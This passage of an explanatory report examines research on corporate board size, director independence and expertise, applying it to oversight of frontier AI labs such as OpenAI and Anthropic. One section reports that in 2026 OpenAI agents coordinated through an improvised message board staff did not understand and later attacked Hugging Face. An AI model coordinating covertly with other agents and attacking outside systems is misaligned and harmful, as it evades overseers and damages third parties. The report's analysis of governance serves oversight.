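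To check whether companies simply become less profitable as they grow, the researchers repeated the calculation at eight other employee counts, such as 9,000 and 11,000, where the legal requirements don't change. They found no significant drop at any of them. Companies also didn't cluster just below 10,000 employees, as they would if many managers were holding back hiring to avoid a larger board.

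The researchers also studied the law's introduction, comparing 38 companies that already had more than 10,000 employees in 1975 with 38 smaller ones. Return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points more in the companies that had to move to 16 or 20 directors. These companies could not easily avoid the requirement by cutting staff, because they had little time and German law made dismissals difficult. Their profits seemed to recover in the third year after the law took full effect, which might mean that boards only needed time to absorb the new directors. But in the later data, the drop was even larger when the researchers excluded companies that had recently crossed the employee threshold, so the harm does seem to last.

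This study deserves more weight than all the correlations because the law, not the company, caused much of the difference in board size. However, it covers only a few dozen firms. Many companies below the legal threshold had chosen 16 or more directors anyway, so average board size rose by only about two. When Jenter and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated harm from a large board rose to 5 or 6 points, but they advise treating that figure with caution.

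Employees' representatives hold half the seats on these boards both above and below the threshold, so their presence alone can't explain the drop. But moving from 12 to 16 members adds two directors for the shareholders and two for the employees, and growth may harm a board with two camps more than one whose members all answer to the same people. OpenAI's foundation appoints everyone on the company's board, so it has no such camps. Anthropic's board is closer to the German pattern, since the trust fills four seats and the founders fill three.

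The German results are mixed on whether large boards monitor worse. Chief executives of companies above the threshold were no less likely to leave, and their departures were no less closely tied to poor results. This seems to contradict Yermack, but fewer than 30 chief executives left in the main sample, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Executives weren't paid more either. However, profit margins fell by about 3 percentage points, possibly because of looser cost control, and acquisitions went worse. Over the five trading days around a deal's announcement, the shares of buyers above the threshold returned 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points less.

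The study's findings on acquisitions are the most useful part for an AI lab. Management proposes a deal it wants, and the supervisory board typically has to consent. A lab's directors can face a similar decision about a model release, with management enthusiastic and a case prepared by staff. If larger boards approve worse acquisitions, they may also approve worse safety cases. This is only an analogy, and it rests on 147 deals, but a safety-minded board's work is much closer to approving proposals than to raising return on assets.

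### Seven, 11 or more

No lab board has close to 16 members. Even the smaller German boards had 12, more than the OpenAI foundation's 11, so the experiment can't show whether Anthropic's seven seats are better than 11. The harm also begins at different board sizes in different studies. Almost all of it came below ten directors in Yermack's data, while a large part came above 12 in Germany.

One possible reason is that German companies had to fill the extra seats whether or not they knew of anyone suitable. Jenter and colleagues found hints that directors who joined after a company crossed the threshold were busier and less experienced than existing directors, though the differences weren't statistically significant. A lab that appoints a tenth director because nobody on its board understands biosecurity is in a better position than a company filling a quota. This is a reason to add directors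 only to fill a specific gap, and it means the German figures probably overstate the harm from a well-chosen addition.

A more basic objection to applying any of these findings to a mission-protecting board is that larger boards may reduce profit partly by being more cautious, and a mission-protecting board is meant to be cautious. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that outside directors usually own little of the company. These directors gain little if a project succeeds, but their reputations suffer if it ruins the company, so they may turn down risky projects that would be profitable on average. Larger boards usually have more outsiders. Research that Lehn and colleagues cite also found steadier performance in companies with larger boards.

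The German acquisitions count against this reading. Cautious boards should approve fewer and better deals, but companies above the line made about as many acquisitions as those below it, and investors thought less of those deals. Lost profit doesn't prove poor oversight, but the larger boards seem to have been less careful in the one place where researchers could look at decisions directly.

About 11 people is a reasonable soft ceiling for a lab's board. Above that size, the German evidence points to real harm, and the table shows little further gain in accuracy even under ideal conditions. No study is good enough to settle on a number between seven and 11, so the choice should depend on what the individual directors know. Non-voting observers count towards the ceiling because they also take up time and attention. OpenAI's company board has nine voting members, but when both observers attend,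 it is as hard to coordinate as a board of 11. Including the observers may be worth the added difficulty, since they know the most about testing models.

### How small is too small?

If coordination were the only concern, a board of three would be ideal. Committees, conflicts of interest and departures set the lower limit.

Committees are the first consideration because some are compulsory. According to Linck and colleagues' summary of the American rules for listed companies, the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, must consist entirely of independent directors. The New York Stock Exchange requires the same of the committees that set executives' pay and nominate directors, and Nasdaq's rules are similar but more flexible. A lab that adds a board safety committee to these three has four to fill.

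If each of the four committees has three members, there are 12 places to fill. If no outside director serves on more than two committees, the board needs six outsiders, and the chief executive brings it to seven. Anthropic's board had four outsiders in October 2026, so under this arrangement each would have had to sit on three committees. Two of them were also running companies full time.

A board of seven has no slack, because if one outsider resigns, the remaining five can fill only ten of the 12 committee places unless somebody joins a third committee. A similar gap opens for a single decision when a director has to withdraw because of a conflict of interest. This is likely at a lab, because much of its board is made up of successful executives whose companies may buy its models, compete with it or sell to it. A board of nine with eight outsiders could lose two of them and still staff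 every committee. It would also be less exposed to a run of departures like the one that had left OpenAI with six directors by November 2023. Nine is therefore a more comfortable minimum than seven for a lab that wants working committees, and still well below the sizes at which the German companies got into trouble.

A larger board does not solve every problem with vacancies, however. Anthropic's trust lost its board majority when Jay Kreps resigned, and two more seats might not have prevented this. If the trust had filled five of nine seats, one departure would have left a four-to-four tie. A group with a majority of one loses it when one member leaves, whatever the size of the board. If the trust filled five of seven seats instead, it could lose two directors and still outvote the rest three to two. Without a change in its rights, the trust's best protection is to have a replacement ready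 before anyone resigns.

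## Do independent directors monitor better if they know less than management?

A lab could fill a board seat with one of its own senior researchers, who would already know how the models behave and which test results had worried people. But that researcher would report to the chief executive, would probably own shares that gain from a successful release, and would be judging the work of friends. An outside director has fewer reasons to distort the facts but knows much less about the lab. Economists have built models of this trade-off, and changes to American rules in the early 2000s let them test it.

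### How independence can cost a board information

Harris and Raviv, whose model predicts free-riding on large boards, built it mainly to work out whether insiders or outsiders should control a board. The board makes a decision s, such as how large the company should be. The best choice is a + p, where managers know a and outside directors can learn p if they put in the effort. Profit is

π₀ − (s − (a + p))²

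where π₀ is the most the company could earn. Managers get a personal benefit from a larger company, so they would choose a + p + b. If they decide, this bias costs the company b². If outsiders decide, the bias disappears, but the managers have a reason not to tell them everything about a, because full honesty would lead to a smaller company than the managers want.

Suppose a lab's board has to decide how many weeks to test a model before release, and the loss from a wrong choice is the square of the error in weeks. Management knows the right number but would choose two weeks fewer, for a loss of 4. The outside directors are unbiased but know less, so they typically miss by three weeks in either direction, for a loss of 9. The company is better off if management decides. If management would cut four weeks instead, the loss is 16, and the company is better off if the directors decide. A board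 meant to protect the lab's mission should accept even more ignorance in its directors than this comparison implies, because it worries more about testing too little than about testing too much.

Who controls the board also affects how hard outside directors study. In this model, insiders who control the board hand a decision to the outsiders only if the outsiders have learned something useful. Outsiders who want influence therefore have to study, whereas an outside majority can decide without doing so.

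In Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's model, which Harris and Raviv summarise, a chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the board can also use that information to judge the chief executive. The more closely the board monitors, the less the chief executive shares, so the board may do better by promising not to use what it learns against managers. A lab's board could promise not to penalise anyone for reporting that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold, but it couldn't sensibly extend that promise to people who hide such a crossing.

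Adams and Ferreira also considered splitting the work between a board that advises and a board that monitors. OpenAI has two boards, but nine people sit on both, so anything an executive confides to one board also reaches members of the other.

Experiments by Gillette and colleagues, which Harris and Raviv also describe, found that uninformed outsiders can be useful, despite what these models might suggest. Insiders knew which projects were good but wanted all of them approved. Outsiders didn't know which were good but could veto any project. In the great majority of cases, the board approved only the good projects. However, the average project in the experiments was bad, so outsiders had good reason to say no when they heard nothing convincing. Harris and Raviv suspect that if the average project were good, the board would approve everything, and outside control would add nothing.

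Directors of an AI lab are probably closer to the second case, because they have seen many models released without a catastrophe. Requiring management to prove a model safe before release would put them back in the first case and make even a fairly ignorant director's veto of some use.

### What happened when the rules required outsiders

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which required audit committees to be fully independent. New stock exchange rules then required most companies to have a majority of independent directors. Between 2000 and 2005, the share of large companies with such a majority rose from about 76% to 94%. Many companies had met the requirements before the rules changed, so researchers could compare them with companies that had to change.

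*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) uses data on 2,897 firms, 36% of which did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000. By 2005, the noncompliant firms had raised the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the compliant ones.

The researchers could not observe what directors knew, so they measured information cost through stock analysts, who also study companies from outside. They assumed that a company was harder to understand if few analysts followed it, if the analysts' profit forecasts were far off, or if the forecasts differed widely. They ranked firms on all three measures and averaged the ranks. Across all firms, adding outsiders had no clear effect on performance, but this average concealed two opposite effects:

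| Estimated effect of a ten-point rise in the share of outsiders, 2000–2005 | Low information cost | High information cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +2.9 percentage points | −3.9 percentage points |
| Tobin's Q | +19% | −31% |
| Total stock return over the period | +88 percentage points | −69 percentage points |

These effects are too large to take literally. Without the correction for companies choosing their own boards, the estimated benefit to return on assets in firms with low information costs was about a sixth as large. The estimate for firms with high information costs has another problem, because the main equation in the 2007 draft includes information cost only in combination with the change in the board. If these firms did worse after the technology boom ended in 2000 for some other reason, the equation could wrongly attribute that to their new directors. The direction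 of the effect is more convincing. It held for all three measures of information cost, and the journal version, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas's *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), kept the main finding.

*Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2019) used the turnover test, a more direct measure of monitoring. It followed 1,231 companies over 1996–2009 and matched those that the exchange rules had forced to change their boards with similar companies in the same industry that already complied. Before the rules, at companies without an independent majority, a fall in stock performance from the top quarter of companies to the bottom quarter raised the chance of CEO dismissal by 1.5 percentage points. After these companies had to adopt an independent majority, the effect grew by 2.4 points relative to the comparison companies. It grew most at the companies that had been furthest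 from compliance.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Share prices are public, so directors need willingness rather than inside knowledge to fire a chief executive after a terrible year, and independence seems to make them more willing. But Guo and Masulis did not test whether independent directors uncover bad news that management is hiding, and the results for high-cost firms give reason to doubt that they do. A lab's independent directors will therefore probably be more useful after an incident becomes public than when judging an unreleased model.

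Guo and Masulis also found that it matters who picks the directors. Even at companies that already had an independent majority, chief executives' dismissals followed performance more closely once independent directors took over the nominating committee. The change was larger where the chief executive had sat on that committee. Making the audit and pay committees independent had no significant effect. Earlier researchers had mostly missed the nominating committee's effect because 95% of the companies without an independent majority also lacked an independent nominating committee, which made the two effects hard to separate.

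### Where does a frontier lab fall?

A large listed lab could look easy to understand on the measure based on stock analysts. Anthropic will probably attract dozens of analysts now that the public can buy its shares. But they will forecast its revenue and profit, and a director who understands those forecasts still won't know whether a model can break into a hospital network.

A better index for a lab would count the outsiders who can test its models before release, compare its safety claims with what people later discovered, and measure how much experts disagree about the danger. Nobody has built one, but frontier labs would probably rank among the hardest companies for outsiders to assess, because few outsiders see unreleased models, experts disagree about the risks, and the events at OpenAI in summer 2026 show how wrong a lab can be about its own systems.

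According to the Not For Private Gain update, OpenAI staff noticed in May that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. In late June, responders traced suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents later attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

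This failure complicates the theory because OpenAI's managers did not understand the message board either. Duchin and colleagues distinguish facts that only insiders know from uncertainty that everyone faces, and only the first puts outsiders at a disadvantage. A director who asked what the agents were saying to each other would therefore have been at little disadvantage, but only if the director knew the message board existed. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told any director about it before the attack.

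The other evidence for giving insiders more influence comes from Coles and colleagues, who found that Tobin's Q rose with the share of insiders on the boards of research-heavy companies. Insiders may well understand research projects that outsiders would wrongly reject. But the finding is only a correlation, and Tobin's Q reflects value to investors, who may gain from a release that the lab's mission would rule out. A lab can also use insiders' knowledge without giving them votes. The exchange rules require outside directors to meet regularly without management, and a lab's directors could use some of that time to question the people who ran the tests.

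### Independent of whom?

Under the American exchange rules, directors are not independent if they have worked for the company in the past three years, have a close relative who has, or work for a firm that does business with it. These rules mainly protect independence from management. But a chief executive can still favour friends who pass every legal test. Guo and Masulis give this as one reason to keep chief executives out of nominations.

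Independence from investors gets less attention because most governance research treats investors as the people a board should serve. In Harris and Raviv's model, outside directors perfectly represent the owners' interests. A venture capitalist with a large stake might be excellent at catching a chief executive who exaggerates sales, but would also have a strong reason to oppose delaying a profitable AI model. A board meant to protect the lab's mission therefore needs directors who are independent of investors as well as management.

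The third kind is independence from financial and personal ties to the AI industry. A director may have no tie to a lab's managers or investors but own shares in a chip company that would suffer if AI development slowed. Another may have spent years working alongside the lab's researchers. Safety experts are especially likely to have such ties because many have worked at frontier labs. No exchange rule covers this kind of independence, and enforcing it strictly would exclude many of the people who know most about testing models.

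Financial independence also has a drawback. In the model, outside directors inform themselves because they own part of the company, and Guo and Masulis note that real independent directors' small stakes weaken their incentive to monitor. A director with no stake needs another reason to work hard, such as reputation or belief in the mission.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI defends the overlap between its boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and advance the mission and commercial success together. Research on how hard it is for outside directors to get information gives this argument some support. Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board read its board papers and question its executives, while a separate foundation board would have to learn about the company second-hand.

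Nine people approve OpenAI's plans as directors of the company and oversee those plans as directors of its foundation. Not For Private Gain considers this one of the biggest challenges to the foundation's independent oversight. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* went further and described the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. The best public evidence against this is testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter said that the committee had formally requested two model delays and had met no pushback. But Kolter is one of the few foundation directors without a vote on the company's board, so his testimony also supports the separation that critics want.

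When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it accepted several conditions meant to keep the foundation independent. Its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires directors who sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company to take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the company helps train its own overseers. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered the outlet's questions about possible safeguards for the foundation's independence.

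The agreement also gave OpenAI a year to have at least one "current" foundation director, besides the safety committee's chair, serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI said at the time that a second director would "transition" to this role, which suggested that someone on both boards would give up their company seat. No one did, and OpenAI instead appointed Paul Christiano from outside about six weeks before the deadline. This satisfies the version of the requirement in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which calls only for two directors who are not on the company's board.

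Choosing Christiano had one clear advantage, which is that he knows far more about testing models than any of the directors who might have moved. The OpenAI Foundation also presented him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. But the nine shared directors can outvote the other two at the foundation, so the separation depends on whether the nine listen to them.

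Directors' financial interests raise a different concern. A document shown in court in May 2026 listed more than $2 billion of Altman's holdings in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Outlook Business reported that Altman denies wrongdoing and says he avoids conflicts by following company rules. He has repeatedly said he owns no direct stake in OpenAI, though Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he confirmed an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator.

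The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign document highly critical of the company, lists a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the outside director Adam D'Angelo all hold equity. It also lists Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI. The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing. A list of holdings can't prove that, because it doesn't show who took part in each decision or whether OpenAI paid a fair price.

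However, a director's financial stake can matter for safety even if every contract was fair. Directors with shares in a chip supplier can sit out the board's vote on the supplier's contract, but they can't so easily avoid every decision about pausing training. A long pause could reduce demand for chips, and the directors' legal duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions doesn't remove their financial interest.

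The outside directors' jobs also tie them to OpenAI. The report card describes Bret Taylor's company, Sierra, as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

The database that Duchin and colleagues used does not count directors as independent if they work for a customer or supplier. Vélez and Vince would fail that standard, and Taylor probably would too. That leaves five independent directors out of nine on the company's board, or four if D'Angelo's reported stake in a supplier also counts against him. OpenAI's promise of an independent majority may therefore depend on how its board defines "independent". The database's standard is crude, though, because it would also reject Christiano for having worked at OpenAI until 2021, even though he may be more willing than most to challenge a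 safety claim.

No investor appoints any of these directors, but the foundation is itself a large investor. It received 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI says this aligns long-term incentives, and the money is meant for charitable work. But a safety decision that lowers the share price also makes the foundation poorer, so directors who care about its charitable work could feel pressure to protect the price even if they own no shares.

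### Who chooses Anthropic's majority?

Anthropic has tried to separate the power to choose directors from financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's arrangements insulate its members from any such interest so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. The trust's special shares pay nothing. This separation is cleaner than OpenAI's, and research on nominating committees suggests that a board can monitor better when someone independent chooses its directors.

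A disinterested trustee can still choose a director who isn't independent, such as someone who admires the chief executive or has money in AI companies. Outsiders have little way to check how the trustees choose, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the trust to a senior job at Anthropic also shows how close the trust and the company can be.

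The founders' power to elect the other three directors makes the board less dependent on investors and more dependent on management. Anthropic's share-sale filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, justifies this power by describing the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of the present founders, but they run the company, and the board is supposed to catch their mistakes. Once most of them have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This will make it harder for investors to take over quickly, but also harder to remove a weak director.

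Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating committee, KSL reported. Guo and Masulis found the largest improvement in monitoring at companies that had to end a similar arrangement. Amodei isn't the chief executive, but she is his deputy and sister.

Her place on the committee matters more because the trust fully controls only three of its four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that the fourth belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The founders also choose three directors, so the designated director holds the deciding vote whenever the two groups disagree.

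Employees may not be neutral judges of a director. They know more about the lab than the trustees do, and some would surely support a director who was tough on safety. But many own shares, and all work for the people the director would oversee. OpenAI's staff revolted when its board fired Altman in 2023, and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists that revolt among the pressures that brought him back. Anthropic's filing does at least exclude the co-founders from the employee vote.

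The trust can avoid such a vote by nominating someone the committee is sure to accept. That would be the easiest way to fill the seat, but it could rule out the candidates most likely to challenge management.

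## Which kinds of director expertise improve monitoring?

Directors who are free to challenge management also need to know what to challenge. Those who have worked in the company's industry should find this easier, but they may also sympathise with its managers or move in the same social circles. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) tests whether such directors at large American companies are better described as "expert monitors" or "compromised monitors".

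### Directors who know the industry

The study covered 445 companies from the S&P 500 index between 2000 and 2007, excluding banks and utilities. It classed independent directors as industry experts if they had served as a director or executive at another company in the same broad industry. About a quarter qualified. Because this definition relies on work history, it includes former executives who learned little and leaves out academics who have studied an industry for decades.

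Wang and colleagues mainly looked for signs of manipulated earnings in unusual accruals, which averaged 5% of a company's assets. Raising the share of experts on the audit committee from zero to 40%, a range that covers the middle half of the sample, reduced unusual accruals by about 1.3 percentage points, or a quarter of the average. It also reduced the chance of deliberate misreporting by 1.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 8.4%. The accruals estimate compares each company with itself in other years, so permanent differences between companies can't explain it. The misreporting estimate doesn't make this comparison and is statistically weaker.

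The effects depended on which committee the experts sat on. Experts on the full board had no clear effect on accruals, probably because many directors never examine the accounts closely. Experts affected the chief executive's pay only when they sat on the pay committee. By the study's estimate, replacing one of that committee's four members with an industry expert would lower the chief executive's pay by about 6%. This is mildly encouraging for OpenAI's board, whose two machine learning researchers sit on the safety committee, where their knowledge should be most useful if they see the detailed evidence.

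Only experts who had worked in the industry within the past ten years clearly reduced unusual accruals, and the effect was about twice as large for those who had held accounting jobs there. A general accounting background made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for industry experience, though earlier studies had found that it helped. By analogy, a former bank risk officer such as the OpenAI director Robin Vince is probably less able to check a safety claim than someone who has recently tested AI models. AI changes much faster than accounting, so AI experience presumably goes out of date in well under ten years.

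Wang and colleagues also examined 762 acquisitions. Directors who knew the target's industry made no clear difference to the buyer's returns overall, but they improved returns when the target was in a different industry from the buyer. A lab's directors may likewise need to know biology to judge a biological safety claim, even if they already understand software.

Industry experts may also be an exception to Duchin and colleagues' finding that adding outside directors hurts companies that are hard to understand. In Wang and colleagues' data, experts clearly reduced unusual accruals only at companies whose share prices moved a lot for company-specific reasons, which suggests that people outside those companies knew little about them. *Do Independent Expert Directors Matter?* (Masulis, Ruzzier and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern in S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2008, using nearly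 the same definition of an expert. Companies with more experts had a higher market value relative to book value, but only if few analysts followed the company or the analysts disagreed. The relation also held only for companies that spent money on research. Frontier labs do a lot of research and are hard to assess, so they should gain more than most companies from directors who know the field.

Neither study proves that experts cause better monitoring. Directors' careers suffer when a company's accounts turn out to be false, so experts may avoid companies whose accounts look suspicious. To account for this, both groups of researchers predicted how many experts a company had from the number of nearby companies in related but not competing lines of business, because a company with many such neighbours can recruit experts more easily. This method made Wang and colleagues' estimated effect on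 accruals about five times larger. But the predictions were weak, which can make the method very unreliable, so the larger estimate deserves little weight.

### Chief executives and mixed boards

Many of the labs' outside directors run other companies. *Why do firms appoint CEOs as outside directors?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010) found that investors reacted more favourably when a company appointed an outside chief executive to its board for the first time than when it appointed an outside director who was not a chief executive. But these appointments had no measurable effect on the company's operating performance, its decisions or its own chief executive's pay. The one exception was that performance fell after a company appointed an "interlocked" director, typically an executive of a company on whose board one of its own executives sat.

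Chief executives tended to join the boards of large, established companies that resembled their own, so investors may have taken the appointment as a sign that the company was already sound. A lab that appoints a famous chief executive to its board before selling shares could reassure investors in the same way without getting better at checking its models.

Boards also differ in how many industries their members know. Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja (2009), in *The Benefits of Focus vs. Heterogeneity*, measured this mix from directors' seats on other companies' boards, as

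1 − Σ dₖ²

where dₖ is the share of those seats in industry k. If a board's members hold four other seats, two in software, one in banking and one in medicine, the result is 1 − (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 0.63. A board whose members' other seats were all in software would score zero.

The data covered 5,597 firm-years from 2001 to 2006. Moving from a board more focused than three-quarters of the sample to one more mixed than three-quarters lowered the ratio of market value to book value by 0.18. The average ratio was 1.4. Mixed boards also tied less of the chief executive's pay to performance. The researchers think that directors with different backgrounds find it harder to coordinate.

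This is weak evidence against mixing fields on a lab's board. The measure leaves out directors with no other board seats, and many scientists would have none. Market value is also a poor indicator of safety. Still, the result suggests that each added field has a drawback.

### Bank experts and the financial crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed bank directors for not understanding their banks. Citigroup reportedly had no independent director with extensive experience in banking and finance before its enormous mortgage losses. The concern persists in Germany. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) found that the competence of bank boards there had improved only slightly despite new legislation.

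Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, found that American banks and similar institutions with more than $1 billion in assets did worse in the financial crisis if more of their independent directors were financial experts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance was the problem. When the proportion of experts among independent directors was one standard deviation higher, shares fell by a further 5% over 2007 and 2008, compared with an average fall of 40%. Before the crisis, banks with more experts had more volatile share prices, and the larger ones also held less capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. Shareholders had benefited from this extra risk in 2006.

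The relation between expertise and crisis losses disappeared in the full sample when the researchers accounted for property lending and other exposures, but it remained in the larger half of the banks. Banks that wanted to take risks may also have recruited people from finance, in which case the experts didn't cause the risk-taking. The published version of *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) reported that the results did not come from powerful chief executives choosing experts who would approve risky plans. That rules out one form of this explanation, but a board as a whole could still have wanted more risk and recruited experts for that reason.

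The definition of an expert was also very broad. It included accountants, business professors and professional investors, and only 12% of the experts were commercial bankers. According to Minton and colleagues, Fernandes and Fich got very different results when they measured years of banking experience instead. So the 2010 finding may apply more to people from finance in general than to people who know banking.

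*When experts become liabilities*, by Almandoz and Tilcsik, did look at bankers. It defined a domain expert as a director whose main professional experience was in the company's own industry. According to their summary, *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016), they followed 1,307 American banks from 1996 to 2012 and found no clear overall relation between the share of bankers on a board and the bank's survival. But among banks that were growing quickly, lending in unusual markets or facing intense local competition, those with more bankers on the board failed more often.

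Interviews with directors and chief executives suggested that this was partly because bankers relied on old habits and trusted their own forecasts too much, and partly because the other directors deferred to them. One expert director described lending when the market would not, "because you know better".

Frontier labs also grow quickly in unpredictable markets, so this is a reason not to fill a lab's board with AI researchers, though not a reason to have none. Most of the banks already had at least two bankers among about ten directors, whereas the two labs' company boards have almost no AI researchers with a vote.

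### Why expertise can make a board bolder

Suppose releasing a model would bring a benefit of 10 if it is safe and cause harm of 90 if it isn't. A director who counts both in full should approve the release only if the probability of harm is below

benefit ÷ (benefit + harm)

which is 10%. A director who counts only 10 of the 90, because other people would bear the rest, will approve at any probability below 50%.

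If both directors know little about AI and guess that the probability is 60%, both will refuse. If they then learn that the true probability is 20%, the director who counts all the harm still refuses but the other approves, so learning more has made the second director more dangerous. Expertise can also lead to more caution. If both had first guessed 5%, learning that it was 20% would have changed the first director's vote from yes to no, while the second would have approved either way. Expertise improves a director's estimate of the risk, but incentives determine how much risk the director will accept.

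Minton and colleagues explain the behaviour of bank experts similarly. Because governments insure deposits and may rescue large banks, shareholders keep the gains from risky lending while others bear part of the losses. A director who serves shareholders and understands this has a reason to support more risk.

*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) examined 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009 and found that those with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk but did not perform better. The same explanation fits less well here, because cooperative banks belong to their members rather than to outside investors seeking high returns. The researchers suspected that overconfidence among entrepreneurs on the boards played a role.

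An AI lab has both problems, conflicting financial interests and overconfidence. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the lab, so an expert with a large stake in it has reason to discount that harm. Requiring directors to put the mission first should make them give the harm more weight, but it doesn't correct overconfidence, which affects their estimate of the risk.

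Experts can also use their knowledge to benefit their main employers. Knyazeva and colleagues describe research by Güner, Malmendier and Tate in which companies with commercial bankers on their boards took out larger loans, and those with investment bankers issued more public debt. Companies with bankers on their boards also did worse after acquisitions.

The same kind of expert can become more cautious when circumstances change. Chen (2013), in *Does Industry-Specific Expertise Improve Board Functioning?*, studied 173 changes of chief executive at banks between 1995 and 2010. After a board forced out its chief executive, banks with more independent financial experts improved more and took less risk. Chen thinks these directors were better at choosing and supervising a successor. The recent failure had probably also changed what they wanted.

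### Doctors on hospital boards

Evidence from hospitals is more relevant to safety because researchers can measure quality of care as well as profit. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* (Sarto and Veronesi, 2016) reviewed 19 quantitative studies of clinicians in senior positions, most of which covered boards. The large majority found benefits. In one study of 102 English hospital trusts, those with more clinicians on their boards had higher ratings for quality of care. Another study, of 142 nonprofit American hospitals, found better care processes at those with more physicians on their boards.

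The financial results were less consistent. In the review's largest study, which covered 1,220 American hospitals, those with more doctors in governance and management had higher costs per admission. *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* (2024), a later review, includes a study in which medical leadership was associated with lower mortality and higher patient satisfaction but worse finances. A board meant to protect a mission could reasonably accept that trade-off.

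However, 84% of the studies in Sarto and Veronesi's review compared hospitals at a single point in time, so good hospitals may simply be more willing to put doctors on their boards. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (2022) found that hospitals with physician chief executives had better patient recommendation ratings, but the advantage disappeared after adjustment for other differences.

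If doctors on boards do improve care, their incentives may be part of the reason. *Addressing the consequences of the corporatization of reproductive medicine* (2024) warns that a doctor's duty to patients can conflict with a director's duty to the company. That conflict is a problem for an ordinary company, but it is close to what a board needs if its job is to protect a mission. AI researchers have no equivalent. They don't need a licence to practise, so no professional body can take one away for approving an unsafe model.

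Engineers on the boards of aircraft makers would be another useful comparison, but there are too few large manufacturers for a similar statistical study. Technical training at the top wasn't sufficient at Boeing, whose chairman and chief executive during the two 737 MAX crashes, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer. But he was also responsible for the company's commercial results, so we can infer little from his case about what an independent engineer would have done.

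### What cybersecurity experts notice

In *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) studied how directors oversee cybersecurity, a technical risk that most of them don't understand. They interviewed 20 directors, five of whom had cybersecurity expertise, and 18 other people: 11 executives responsible for security and seven consultants. Directors with and without expertise did many of the same things, such as receiving regular reports and questioning the head of security. But the expert directors described much of the other directors' questioning as superficial. Directors without expertise asked how the company was doing, or whether an attack in the news could happen to it. Some took questions from published lists but could not judge the answers or ask a useful follow-up.

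Most of the directors without expertise saw no such problem. The researchers sorted interviewees by whether they thought expertise substantially affected a director's questions:

| Interviewees | Yes | Mixed | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors without expertise | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Directors with expertise | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Security executives and consultants | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Directors without expertise were also less likely to worry that security executives might filter their reports. This is a serious problem for any board that decides for itself whether it needs more experts, because directors who lack expertise may be the least likely to see the need for it.

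At one company, an expert director asked for an independent security review, though they could not name a specific worry. The head of security said the review would not have happened otherwise and called it a "kick in the ass" the company needed. At another company, a director without expertise held regular, detailed meetings with the security executives. One of the executives described the meetings as three to four hours of training for the director.

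The study is limited because the researchers found interviewees through referrals, and experts have an obvious reason to believe expertise matters. Interviews also can't show whether companies with expert directors suffer fewer breaches. But the executives' agreement is fairly convincing, because a more expert board makes their own work harder.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

The cybersecurity interviews and the research on manipulated earnings are mostly about detecting problems, and both suggest that directors who know the subject are better at it. The bank studies are more about what directors want once they understand a risk, although overconfidence can also stop them from seeing the risk.

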